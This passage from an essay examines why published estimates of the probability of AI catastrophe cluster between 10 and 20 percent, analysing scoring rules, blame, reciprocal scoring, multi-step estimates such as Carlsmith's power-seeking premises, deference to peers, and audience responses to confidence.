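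In conversation, people often apply a stricter rule that nobody should go above 99 percent or below 1 percent without a special reason. AGB, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who works in finance, questioned this rule in a discussion where others had argued that one could hardly be more than 99 percent confident that humanity would die out within a billion years. AGB suspected that they were attached to 99 because they thought in percentages. People in finance think in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, and might treat one basis point as the natural number for something very unlikely.

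AGB also gave an argument for an extreme number. Suppose civilisation has a 50 percent chance of lasting another 10,000 years, then a 50 percent chance of lasting the next 20,000, and so on, with the period doubling each time. Its chance of lasting a billion years is then roughly 0.001 percent.

One member replied that people should be very hesitant to go above 99 percent without a good argument, whatever units they use, and that the burden of proof grows as they approach certainty. The member added that splitting an event into many steps doesn't settle how likely it is, because extinction next year also requires billions of separate deaths. The likelihood depends on whether a single cause could produce all of them.

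AGB answered that someone used to counting in millionths would have set the limit at 999,999 in a million, and asked what calculation justified 99 percent. AGB added that capping confidence in one estimate can force extreme confidence in another. For example, if the chance of surviving each millennium is capped at 99.99 percent, the chance of surviving a billion years is practically zero. Another member replied that the possibility of the model being wrong usually matters more than the probability it gives. A fair coin has about a one in a billion chance of landing heads 30 times in a row, but if a stranger produces the coin, the main worry is that it isn't fair.

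A later contributor tried to base the limit on track records. The contributor estimated being wrong slightly under 1 percent of the time when utterly confident, partly from misreading questions. But about 15 percent of the things that political experts in Tetlock's early research were sure of turned out to be false. The contributor suggested that the experts' record could justify treating 10 to 90 percent as the range of reasonable probabilities.

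With a floor at 10 percent, everyone whose p(doom) is below 10 would move up to the bottom of the middle range, while pessimists would come down only as far as 90. That would fit the popularity of 10 percent among public figures, though 10 is also a convenient round number, and nobody has shown that they reached it this way. The rule also breaks down when people apply it to several dangers, because ten unrelated catastrophes with a 10 percent chance each would give a 65 percent chance of at least one. The contributor evidently didn't follow it strictly, since they put the risk of direct extinction from nuclear war or climate change this century below 0.1 percent.

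### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Forecasters in a tournament might be expected to shade their numbers toward the middle to protect their scores. The Brier score gives them no reason to. Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and r the one they report. The score will be (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

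Multiplying this out gives p − 2pr + r², which is the same as

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second part doesn't depend on the report. The first part is never negative, and it is zero only when r equals p. Since lower scores are better, the forecaster does best by reporting exactly what they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

The proof also shows that shading increases a forecaster's expected penalty by the square of the distance between belief and report. For a pessimist who believes 80 percent and reports 20, the increase is 0.36, more than the 0.25 that a forecaster scores by always saying 50 percent. For a sceptic who believes 2 percent and reports 10, it is only 0.0064. The Brier score therefore does little to discourage people at the bottom of the scale from rounding up into the middle range, though it never rewards them for doing so.

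### When big misses cost too much

Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that proper scoring rules guarantee honesty only for people who want the best average score and don't mind risk. Real forecasters may fear one embarrassing failure more than they value many small successes. Ezra Karger, an economist and research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, described this problem among US intelligence analysts in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He said that a bad forecast may make an analyst look bad, while a good one may be forgotten.

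To see what this fear could do, imagine that blame grows with the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Small errors then cost almost nothing and large ones are disastrous. The forecaster wants to make p(1 − r)⁴ + (1 − p)r⁴ as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(r/(1 − r))³ = p/(1 − p).

The forecaster's reported odds are the cube root of the odds they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80 percent has odds of 4 to 1. The cube root of 4 is about 1.59, so they report 61 percent. Under the milder assumption that blame grows as the cube of the error, the reported odds are the square root of the believed odds.

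| Belief | Best report if blame grows as the cube | Best report if it grows as the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| 1% | 9% | 18% |
| 2% | 12.5% | 21% |
| 5% | 19% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 67% | 61% |
| 95% | 81% | 73% |

Fear of large errors pulls every reported estimate toward 50 percent, which can move low estimates into the middle range of 10 to 20 percent. If blame grows as the cube of the error, anyone who believes the probability is between about 1.2 and 5.9 percent will report a figure in that range. Nobody has measured how blame grows, so the cube is only an illustration, but any power above two pulls estimates in the same direction. This caution could make sceptics report moderate estimates, but it could never bring a pessimist's estimate below 50 percent.

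Something else would have to bring high estimates down to the middle range. The cause might be that people get more blame for a false alarm than for failing to predict a disaster. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, someone who believes 80 percent would report 20 only if an error of the same size were penalised 16 times as heavily after a false alarm as after a missed disaster. To raise a sceptic from 1 to 10 percent, the missed disaster would have to be penalised 11 times as heavily as the false alarm. One set of penalties can't do both, so if blame explains why both groups end up in the middle, they must be afraid of different critics. For example, a pessimist might worry about seeming hysterical to the public, while a sceptic worries about seeming reckless to colleagues in AI safety.

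### Contests with one winner

Competition can push forecasters away from the middle. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe an event has a 20 percent chance, and there is a single prize for the best score. If they all say 20 percent, they tie, and each can expect a one in eleven share. If one says zero instead, that forecaster wins outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 80 percent of the time. Saying zero gives a worse expected Brier score but a much better chance at the prize.

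If everybody moves to zero, they tie again, and the best tactic is to report a higher probability. A forecaster who does this alone wins the whole prize in the 20 percent of cases where the event happens, which still beats a one in eleven share. A contest like this rewards people for giving different forecasts from everyone else. Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who want to outperform a rival should exaggerate their probabilities toward zero or one. Jens Witkowski and colleagues later designed a contest that avoids the problem by holding a lottery on each question. More accurate forecasts give a better chance of winning each lottery, and the prize goes to whoever wins the most.

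Public argument about AI is somewhat like a contest, since the person with the boldest estimate may get the most attention. That could help explain the group of public figures with estimates above 70 percent, and LeCun's comparison with an asteroid. It can't explain a cluster in the middle, where a newcomer's estimate wouldn't stand out.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Tetlock, Karger and Pavel Atanasov call ordinary tournaments "misaligned" with forecasting existential risk in *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), because such tournaments can't score distant or unrepeatable events. They favour reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team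 to work hard and report honestly, each person's best guess at that team's median is their own best guess at the truth.

Honesty isn't the only stable outcome, however. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all agree. They could agree on a carefully researched 500 million, but they would win just as much by agreeing on zero, and nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. Recruiting at least one person whom the others know to be diligent fixes this, because copying a lazy answer no longer wins the prize. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander noted the opposite danger, that good forecasters will expect bad ones to give bad answers and will copy them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people asked to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might simply report 50 percent.

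Reciprocal scoring did well in a test. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities a few weeks ahead, including Covid cases and oil prices. They told one group that the most accurate would win a bonus. They told a second, the reciprocal scoring group, that the bonus would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters. A third group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the first two groups scored almost the same (−0.53 and −0.52) and did much better than the third (−0.34). On a second measure, which used the participants' full range of predictions, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

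This is weaker evidence for questions about doom. Lehmann points out that participants may have assumed superforecasters would be close to the truth, which would make predicting their forecasts much the same as predicting the outcome. The bonuses also went only to the top five people in each group, so even the group competing on accuracy had some reason to gamble.

The prize pulls forecasters' reports away from their beliefs when they know that others disagree. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, people care partly about being right and partly about the prize, and their best report is a weighted average of what they believe and what they expect others to say. For a researcher who believes 60 percent, expects a median of 5 percent, and gives the prize three times as much weight as being right, the best report is (60 + 3 × 5)/4, or about 19 percent. This is harmless under the model's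 assumption that everyone's evidence is equally good and unbiased, because people then expect the average to match their own belief. But a well-informed outlier on AI risk has heard the others' opinions and knows that the average will differ from their own.

Lehmann illustrates the loss of knowledge with a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure fact, the whole team has only a 0.5 percent chance of missing it, so it's safe to use. A large team helps with an untranslated article, but not with an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

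Reciprocal scoring pulls outliers toward the median they expect, which may not be in the middle range. Among superforecasters who give AI extinction a less than 1 percent chance, it would pull a middle estimate down. It also had little opportunity to affect the best-known results of the XPT, because the tournament asked for people's own beliefs separately, without payment, and its report mostly used those answers.

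### When a guess about colleagues passes for a belief

Predictions of other people's answers can also mislead when someone reports them as the forecasters' own beliefs. The first LEAP report, in 2025, said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum spotted the difference, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of the panel will choose that scenario.

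The two numbers can be far apart. Say that an expert gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 percent to choose it if it doesn't. The survey scored answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer was the average share they expected:

0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15 = 21.5 percent.

An expert who gave rapid progress a 90 percent chance and held the same view of the panel should have answered 73.5. A reader who took these answers for beliefs would think both experts were more moderate than they are, and would think the sceptic's estimate was double what it is.

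The published figure may combine both kinds of answer, because at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The institute had reason to ask it this way, since in 2030 it can check what the panel chooses, while people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. The question was about the pace of AI progress, not catastrophe, so the error doesn't change anyone's stated p(doom). But it shows how easily a survey about other people's opinions can produce a moderate number that hardly anyone believes.

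### Nobody collects on a correct forecast of extinction

Forecasts of extinction have an incentive problem that no scoring rule can fix. Lehmann describes a manager who asks an employee for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter, and who will pay for the answer only after the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, the employee gets nothing. The employee should therefore say zero, whatever the real risk, because zero is the best answer in the only case where the employee gets paid.

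If forecasts go unscored after a disaster, the expected Brier loss is only (1 − p)r², where p is the probability the forecaster believes and r is the one they report. This loss is smallest when r is zero. Zero is also the best report if blame grows with the fourth power of the error. A forecaster who cares only about how survivors will judge them therefore has no reason to give an estimate of extinction above zero. People who raise a low number because they fear blame must be thinking of critics who can judge them now.

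High estimates can lose credibility as the years pass, even when they were reasonable. If one person puts the chance of extinction within a decade at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, a year of survival is only slight evidence for the lower estimate, but a careless observer may count it as another failed prediction by the pessimist.

Someone who expects that reaction can protect themselves by giving a lower number or leaving out the deadline. Six of the ten prominent people in the earlier table give no deadline, although some may never have been asked for one.

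Sceptics see a bias in the other direction. One critic of the term p(doom) argued that people who warn of catastrophe can win attention and funding immediately, and don't expect to be around if they turn out to be right. Both complaints are plausible, and both arise because a forecaster's rewards must come before the outcome.

Unlike extinction, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive to blame whoever had dismissed the danger. Forecasters who fear that blame have a reason to raise their estimates of such a disaster but not their estimates of extinction. If this fear matters much, the gap between the two estimates should be wider in public statements than in anonymous ones.

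## Could honest uncertainty produce these numbers?

A person who doesn't care about scores, critics or attention could still put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12 percent. They might be unsure which theory of AI is right, or think a catastrophe would require several things to go wrong. They might also trust other people's judgement about as much as their own.

### Averaging over rival theories

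Suppose a reader takes three theories seriously. In the first, AI remains a tool that people can control, and the chance of existential catastrophe is 1 percent. In the second, AI becomes very powerful but gives plenty of warning before anything terrible happens, and the chance is 10 percent. In the third, machines far more capable than people pursue goals that nobody intended, and the chance is 60 percent. The reader thinks the tool theory is 60 percent likely to be right, the warning theory 25 percent and the runaway theory 15 percent. The overall probability is the average of the three figures, weighted by how likely each theory is:

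0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 60 = 12.1 percent.

None of the three theories implies 12 percent, yet 12.1 percent is the only figure consistent with the reader's beliefs. About three quarters of it comes from the theory the reader finds least likely, so it depends heavily on that theory's weight. The table varies that weight and keeps the other two theories in the same proportion to each other.

| Weight on the runaway theory | Overall estimate |
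|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 6.5% |
| 10% | 9.3% |
| 15% | 12.1% |
| 20% | 14.9% |
| 30% | 20.6% |
| 50% | 31.8% |

Any weight from about 11 to 29 percent gives an estimate in the middle range. Few people could say whether they find a theory 12 percent likely or 25, so many slightly different opinions would produce estimates in that range.

Averaging also helps explain why worried people rarely give tiny numbers. One member of the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that people say 5 percent to mean they can't rule out catastrophe. With so much uncertainty, the member argued, some people should say 1 in 20, some 1 in 1,000 and some 1 in a million, but hardly anyone says 0.1 percent. Averaging offers a more innocent explanation, because to reach 0.1 percent overall, a person would have to give the runaway theory less than one chance in 600, even if the other theories carried no risk.

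The same arithmetic can turn near-total ignorance into an alarming number. Another forum member imagined a journalist asking a cosmologist how likely it is that our universe is a simulation and that somebody will switch it off. The cosmologist has no idea, and spreads belief evenly over a hundred orders of magnitude, from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ up to certainty. Half of that belief lies below 1 in 10⁵⁰, but the average is about 1 in 230, nearly all of it from the highest probabilities in the range. The newspaper then prints that average as a prediction.

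A critic replied that an even spread over orders of magnitude isn't a neutral way to express ignorance. A standard method for yes-or-no events would have given 50 percent. The cosmologist's "I don't know" can become 0.4 percent or 50 percent, depending on the method, and neither is in the middle range. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes alignment researcher Jan Leike going along with an interviewer's range of more than 10 and less than 90 percent. That range is probably closer to what plain uncertainty looks like. A person who says 12 percent needs some reason to think the dangerous theory is unlikely but not very unlikely.

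Past scares might help in estimating the risk from AI. One forum discussion used the example of overpopulation, which many serious people in the 1960s and 1970s expected to ruin humanity. Someone who had just heard their arguments might reasonably have given a 10 percent chance that the danger was major, and the same could be true of AI today. But the chance of catastrophe would be lower, because even a major danger might not end in one. If a major danger has even odds of destroying us, a 10 percent chance that the danger is major means a 5 percent chance that it destroys us.

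### Multiplying the steps

Another way to estimate the risk is to list what would have to happen and multiply the probabilities. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

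| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage; this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered; and that is an existential catastrophe | about 25% for these three premises together |

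The first three premises multiply to 21 percent, and all six to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. Raising the first three figures to 80, 90 and 60 percent, with the rest unchanged, would be enough to double the product, so an increase of this size doesn't require a complete change of view.

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly, and pointed out that they give only a lower bound, because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true. He also listed ways the method could mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so give the later ones too low a probability. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, in which case every extra premise lowers the result.

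Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015, for example, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to survive, and gave him roughly even odds at each. But surviving the first three would have shown that the usual rules didn't apply to Trump, so his odds at the rest would then have been much better than even.

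Multiplying moderate probabilities is enough to produce middle estimates by itself. Someone who answers "probably" to six questions, meaning 70 percent each time, ends at 0.7⁶, or about 12 percent. With six steps, any typical answer between about 68 and 76 percent gives a result between 10 and 20 percent. A forecaster whose rule is never to go above 90 percent on a single step can't go above 53 percent overall, however strong the evidence.

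Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version of the argument with three premises. Soares gave them 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent, and thought even this was a bit too low, partly because of the fallacy. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that powerful AI would arrive later than he expected.

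Carlsmith's own figures for the three-premise version still multiply to about 5 percent. He had adjusted his probabilities to make the versions agree, so this doesn't show that the number of steps had no effect. But he and Soares were judging the same three premises, so the number of steps alone can't explain the gap between 5 and 77 percent. Soares accepted that they must disagree substantially about AI itself.

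Carlsmith replied to this kind of criticism in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He granted that there were real questions about the fallacy, but didn't think people should stop splitting claims up, because some events really do require many conditions and a single overall guess can hide how many. A person who feels that doom is 50 percent likely may never have noticed that it depends on six conditions.

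The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a different problem in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* Carlsmith's report asks what would have to happen for humanity to meet a catastrophe, and Lifland suspected that this framing led readers to lower estimates. He thought it might be better to ask what would have to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. The same mild answers could lead to opposite conclusions, depending on which outcome one breaks into steps. If doom requires six things and each is 70 percent likely, the chance of doom is 12 percent. If safety requires six such things instead, the chance of doom is 88 percent.

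Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can lower a pessimist's estimate into the middle range, perhaps further than the evidence justifies, but it can't raise a sceptic's. Someone who would hesitate to say 0.01 percent outright can comfortably reach it by giving each of four steps 10 percent.

### Discounting a persuasive case

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tries to work out why he is uneasy about estimates of doom such as 80 percent by 2070. His own estimate is around 10 percent. He agrees that a sufficiently powerful AI would be dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the coming decades, since the danger could appear first in milder forms, and people might adapt to advanced AI as they did to electricity and the internet.

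Sempere also distrusts long arguments that use imprecise concepts. Many of the ideas he absorbed, such as an AI that wants to dominate the world or rewrites itself to become more intelligent, came from people who were picturing systems quite unlike today's. He isn't sure which of those worries still apply, if any, so he lowers his estimate. He takes a middle position in the dispute over Carlsmith's method. A low product could mean that the method is biased or that catastrophe really does require several things to go wrong, and he would put some probability on each. He felt social pressure to treat Soares's objection as decisive.

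Another of Sempere's main worries is how people come across the arguments. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for danger, and nobody has spent as long on the case against, because people who find the idea absurd work on other things. Whether or not the believers are right, a newcomer will therefore find that they have an answer to everything, just as someone who talked only to Christian theologians would.

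Bayes' rule shows how large the discount might be. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 percent estimate of catastrophe, then reads a case for doom that seems convincing. If such a case would appear 80 percent of the time when the danger is real and only 20 percent of the time when it isn't, the reader should multiply the odds by four, which raises the estimate to 31 percent. But if a devoted community would produce an equally convincing case 60 percent of the time even when the danger isn't real, the odds should rise by only a third, which raises the estimate to 13 percent. So a reader can find the arguments hard to answer and still sincerely hold a middle estimate.

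A defender of Soares replied that people who worry about AI look for flaws in their own arguments much more than religious apologists do. The defender added that the field is old enough for both sides to have found most of the important arguments, so a reader can weigh them without guessing at what has been missed. Social pressure exists, the defender said, but outside this small community it mostly discourages people from taking the danger seriously. These replies reduce the discount but don't eliminate it, and the numbers in the example are only guesses. Sempere admits that some of his distrust comes from a bad experience at a summer camp on rationality, and that he doesn't expect this to persuade others.

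One of his other reasons can't explain a middle estimate such as 10 percent. He says unknown factors should move high probabilities toward 50 percent, which would lower an estimate of 96 percent but never take it down to 10.

### Deferring on purpose

People can also change their estimates simply because others disagree. Epistemic modesty is the view that people should move their estimates toward those of equally qualified people. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2007 that if you would have thought someone as likely as you to be right before hearing their answer, you shouldn't treat the disagreement itself as a sign that they made the mistake.

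David Christensen illustrated the idea with a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out what each diner owes, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Each should think the other is about as likely to be right. In a 2017 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory Lewis defended a strong version of this idea for contested questions in general. He argued that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of any similarly informed person, though they can still keep track of what they would conclude from their own reasoning alone.

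Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year, attacks modesty as a general policy, arguing that experts deserve deference only where they have good reasons to get the answer right. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He had thought it was creating too little money, though its officials knew far more economics than he did. He says the officials faced no personal consequences for being wrong, and the economy improved after the bank changed course. He also objects that modesty depends on whom one counts as a peer, which people can debate endlessly while avoiding the original question.

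This second objection is serious for p(doom). In the earlier example, the researcher's own reasoning gives 50 percent and colleagues say 5 percent. These are odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 19. The midpoint in log odds is 1 to √19, or about 1 to 4.36, which gives the researcher's 19 percent. A plain average would give 27.5 percent, and colleagues with different estimates would also change the result.

| Colleagues' estimate | Average in log odds | Plain average |
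|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 19% | 27.5% |
| 1% | 9% | 25.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 25% |

The median estimate was 25 percent among safety leaders in the 2026 summit poll and 5 percent among AI authors surveyed in 2023, while most superforecasters in the XPT gave less than 1 percent. A researcher who defers to one of these groups could honestly report 37 percent, 19 percent or less than 10 percent, depending on which group it is, even if the degree of deference is the same in each case.

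The choice of average matters as much as the choice of colleagues. A plain average makes sense if one of the two views is right and the researcher can't tell which. The advantage of averaging in log odds is that if everyone later learns something that doubles the odds of catastrophe, they get the same result whether they update before or after averaging, which isn't true of a plain average. But averaging in log odds gives a lot of influence to anyone who is nearly certain. A single colleague with Marc Andreessen's estimate of zero would make the result zero, even if everyone else thought catastrophe was likely.

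Neither method is right when people have separate evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10 percent, and each learns a different reassuring fact that lowers their estimate to 5 percent. Someone who knew both facts should estimate about 2.4 percent, but either average would still be 5 percent.

Modesty should also raise low estimates. A sceptic at 0.1 percent who gives equal weight to the safety leaders' 25 percent would rise to 12.6 percent with a plain average, but only to 1.8 percent by averaging log odds. In these examples, only the sceptic reaches the middle range with a plain average, and only the pessimist does with log odds. If modesty moves people to the middle from both sides, they probably aren't all using the same method or deferring to the same colleagues.

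The computer scientist Scott Aaronson jokes in *On being wrong about AI* that he reached 2 percent by a "rigorous Bayesian methodology". He took the geometric mean of the 50 percent that his friends in the rationalist community would consider sane and the 0.1 percent that his other friends would, so that both groups would sneer at him equally. Averaging the same two numbers in log odds gives 3 percent, and a plain average gives 25 percent. The 2 percent was for one classic scenario, in which a superintelligent machine destroys everyone while pursuing a pointless goal. He gave a much higher chance to catastrophes in which AI plays some part. By October 2026 his public figure was 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom.

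### Two people who moved their own numbers

Geoffrey Hinton is the most prominent example of deference. His own estimate is above 50 percent, but his public one is 10 to 20 percent. About 38 minutes into the recording of his 2024 session with METR, he says of the higher figure, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less", then offers the lower one as plausible given their opinions.

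Most people hear only one of Hinton's two estimates. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his statement that the risk is above 50 percent but leaves out the lower figure, so its readers would place him among the pessimists. TechSpot's readers would place him in the middle, because it quotes his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI takes over, which he calls "just a wild guess", and doesn't mention his own higher estimate.

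If Hinton's own figure is 50 percent and he gives the others equal weight in log odds, their typical estimate must be between 1.2 and 5.9 percent. That range is believable for the people he knows, since the median AI author said 5 percent. A plain average with equal weights couldn't have produced his answer, because it can't fall below 25 percent. Even if everyone else had said zero, he would have had to give his own view a weight of at most 40 percent.

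Hinton surely did no such calculation for what he calls a wild guess. His memory of other people's views was also unreliable. Earlier in the METR recording, he gives Yudkowsky's confidence as 99.999 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this and adds that so high a figure would be insane. An error like that can matter, because if ten people's estimates are averaged in log odds, replacing one estimate of 99.999 percent with 95 percent would lower a group figure of 20 percent to just under 10.

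His motive is also not entirely clear. By "I don't say that because", he could mean that he has changed his mind out of respect for his colleagues, or that he still believes 50 percent and prefers not to say so. His sentence about a plausible figure favours the first reading, but he may have meant both.

In 2025 Liam Robins, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, published his full calculation. He assigned probabilities to eleven claims people could use to reject AI doom, such as that powerful AI isn't coming soon or that it won't try to take over. These implied a 37.5 percent chance of doom. He then multiplied that by 0.75 because past prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters were unworried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and governments seemed unworried too. The result was 3.38 percent. He called the multipliers Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should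 multiply the odds, which would have given 5.1 percent.

A year later Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised his own figure to 42.22 percent and abandoned most of the discount. He now thought that his argument from past prophecies was mistaken, and that he had been wrong to take comfort from developers and officials. Developers had pressed ahead despite the risks, he decided, while officials had either missed them or been too timid to speak, and over the past year both groups had become much more vocal about the danger. He kept only the superforecasters. Their median in the latest LEAP survey for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88 percent, and he gave it a weight of 60 percent:

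0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42 percent.

Robins admits that the weight is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged differently. He would have reported 9 percent if he had given the superforecasters a weight of 80 percent, and 5 percent if he had kept his actual weights but averaged in log odds. The superforecasters were also estimating the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more likely than doom, so their figure for doom should be lower. The estimate from his own reasoning about AI had moved by less than 5 points in a year, but his published number became five times as large, almost entirely because he changed how much he deferred to others and how he calculated the number.

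### Would honest people agree with one another?

Each of these methods could lead a sincere person to say 12 percent. It is harder to explain why people who use different methods and disagree about AI arrive at similar numbers. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps and now says more than 10 percent, while Sempere distrusts such steps and says about 10. Hinton deferred to his acquaintances, and Robins to superforecasters. Yoshua Bengio based his 20 percent partly on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50 percent chance that AI or people would then turn the technology against humanity. Those two figures multiply to more than 25 percent, so he must have allowed for something else. The main reason given in the post *Why I think P(AI doom) ≈ 20%* is that its author can find no great counterargument.

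All these methods require people to more or less guess a number, such as the weight on the runaway theory or on other people's opinions. Someone who thinks an answer looks too high or too low can adjust the guess without being dishonest. Robins says he discounted his original 37.5 percent because it "seemed far too high". Before his 2025 calculations, he believed the risk was between 1 and 5 percent, and they gave a figure in that range. A reader of that first post suspected that he would have chosen different multipliers if his analysis had come out differently. Robins insisted that he started with an open mind, and he may have. But if people adjust their guesses until the answer seems reasonable, the calculation can't explain why 10 to 20 percent seems reasonable to so many of them.

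The example with three theories suggests a rough test. Suppose people honestly disagree about the runaway theory, and their weights on it are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. About 18 percent of them would then give an estimate between 10 and 20 percent, which happens to match the share among the 39 public figures (seven of them). But more than half would give an estimate between 20 and 50 percent, and none of the 39 gives a figure wholly inside that range. The even spread is only an assumption, but most kinds of gradual disagreement would put a good many people in that range.

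People may split into camps, with some accepting the runaway theory almost completely and everyone else giving it little weight. Honest estimates could then leave a gap between the high and low numbers. The answers from safety leaders polled in 2026 don't show this gap, since the most common ones were from 20 to 29 percent. Honest uncertainty seems to fit those answers better than it fits the list of public figures, though the two groups contain different people and the list is far from a fair sample.

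Shared evidence explains why people agree that the danger is worth taking seriously better than it explains why they agree on a particular number. A defender of the sincere explanation could argue that all these people watched the same AI systems improve and read the same arguments, so some agreement is to be expected. But suppose one person starts at 1 percent and another at 10, and both see evidence that is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming. The first goes up to 4.8 percent and the second to 36. Evidence that both interpret in the same way moves them equally far in log odds, so they remain exactly as far apart on that scale as before.

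If shared evidence becomes overwhelming, people who started far apart will come to agree, but near 0 or 100 percent. Weak evidence leaves them close to where they began. Two people can learn to agree that a bent coin lands heads 15 percent of the time by tossing it repeatedly, but nobody can repeat the arrival of superhuman AI. Agreement near 15 percent therefore suggests that people began with similar assumptions, or that they interpret the evidence differently in ways that happen to cancel out.

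People in a small field are quite likely to share assumptions. Carlsmith says that he talks about AI risk mostly with friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about it, and he expects this to distort his thinking in ways that are hard to correct. He and others like him may all be sincere and have good reasons for their figures. But the evidence they share includes one another's estimates, so ten people who say 15 percent after adjusting toward each other have not made ten separate judgements.

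## Are middle estimates socially rewarded?

People may give similar estimates because those numbers make them look good. Someone who says 10 or 20 percent may seem concerned but calm, and therefore responsible and trustworthy. This would explain why estimates cluster only if audiences think better of people who avoid extreme estimates, speakers expect this, and they change their numbers because of it. Some of these could be true without the others. For example, speakers might fear a penalty that audiences would never impose, or know that a bold estimate will make them less credible and give it anyway.

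### Confidence pays until someone checks

Most of the research is about audiences, and much of it suggests that they don't favor cautious speakers. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) report three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and the third showed that an adviser's confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought the adviser had made. Stone said in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) that making extreme likelihood judgments impresses others.

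Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, studied how credible advisers seem when the audience can find out who was right. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser claimed either about 95 percent or about 30 percent confidence, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight each time. A second experiment, with 377 people, included a group who never learned whether their adviser was right. The table gives the average credibility ratings, where higher means more credible.

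| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right every time | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.23 | 2.84 |
| Nothing about the adviser's accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

Confidence made good advisers look better and bad ones look worse. But participants who had no feedback followed confident advisers more closely whether or not the advice was good. They moved their guesses 93 percent of the way toward a confident adviser's answer, compared with 60 percent for a cautious one's. Confidence also discouraged people from checking an adviser's accuracy. In another group, who could learn it by giving up a lottery ticket, 53 percent of those with a cautious adviser did so at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one.

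Nobody can check a p(doom), so people who hear one are most like the group without feedback. On this evidence, sounding sure would help someone persuade the general public.

People don't always lose status when their confidence is proved wrong. In three studies that Kennedy, Anderson and Moore reported in 2013, people who seemed confident gained status in groups and kept it even after the others saw clear evidence that they had overrated themselves. This seemed to contradict earlier experiments on courtroom witnesses, in which a mistake did more damage to a confident witness than to a hesitant one.

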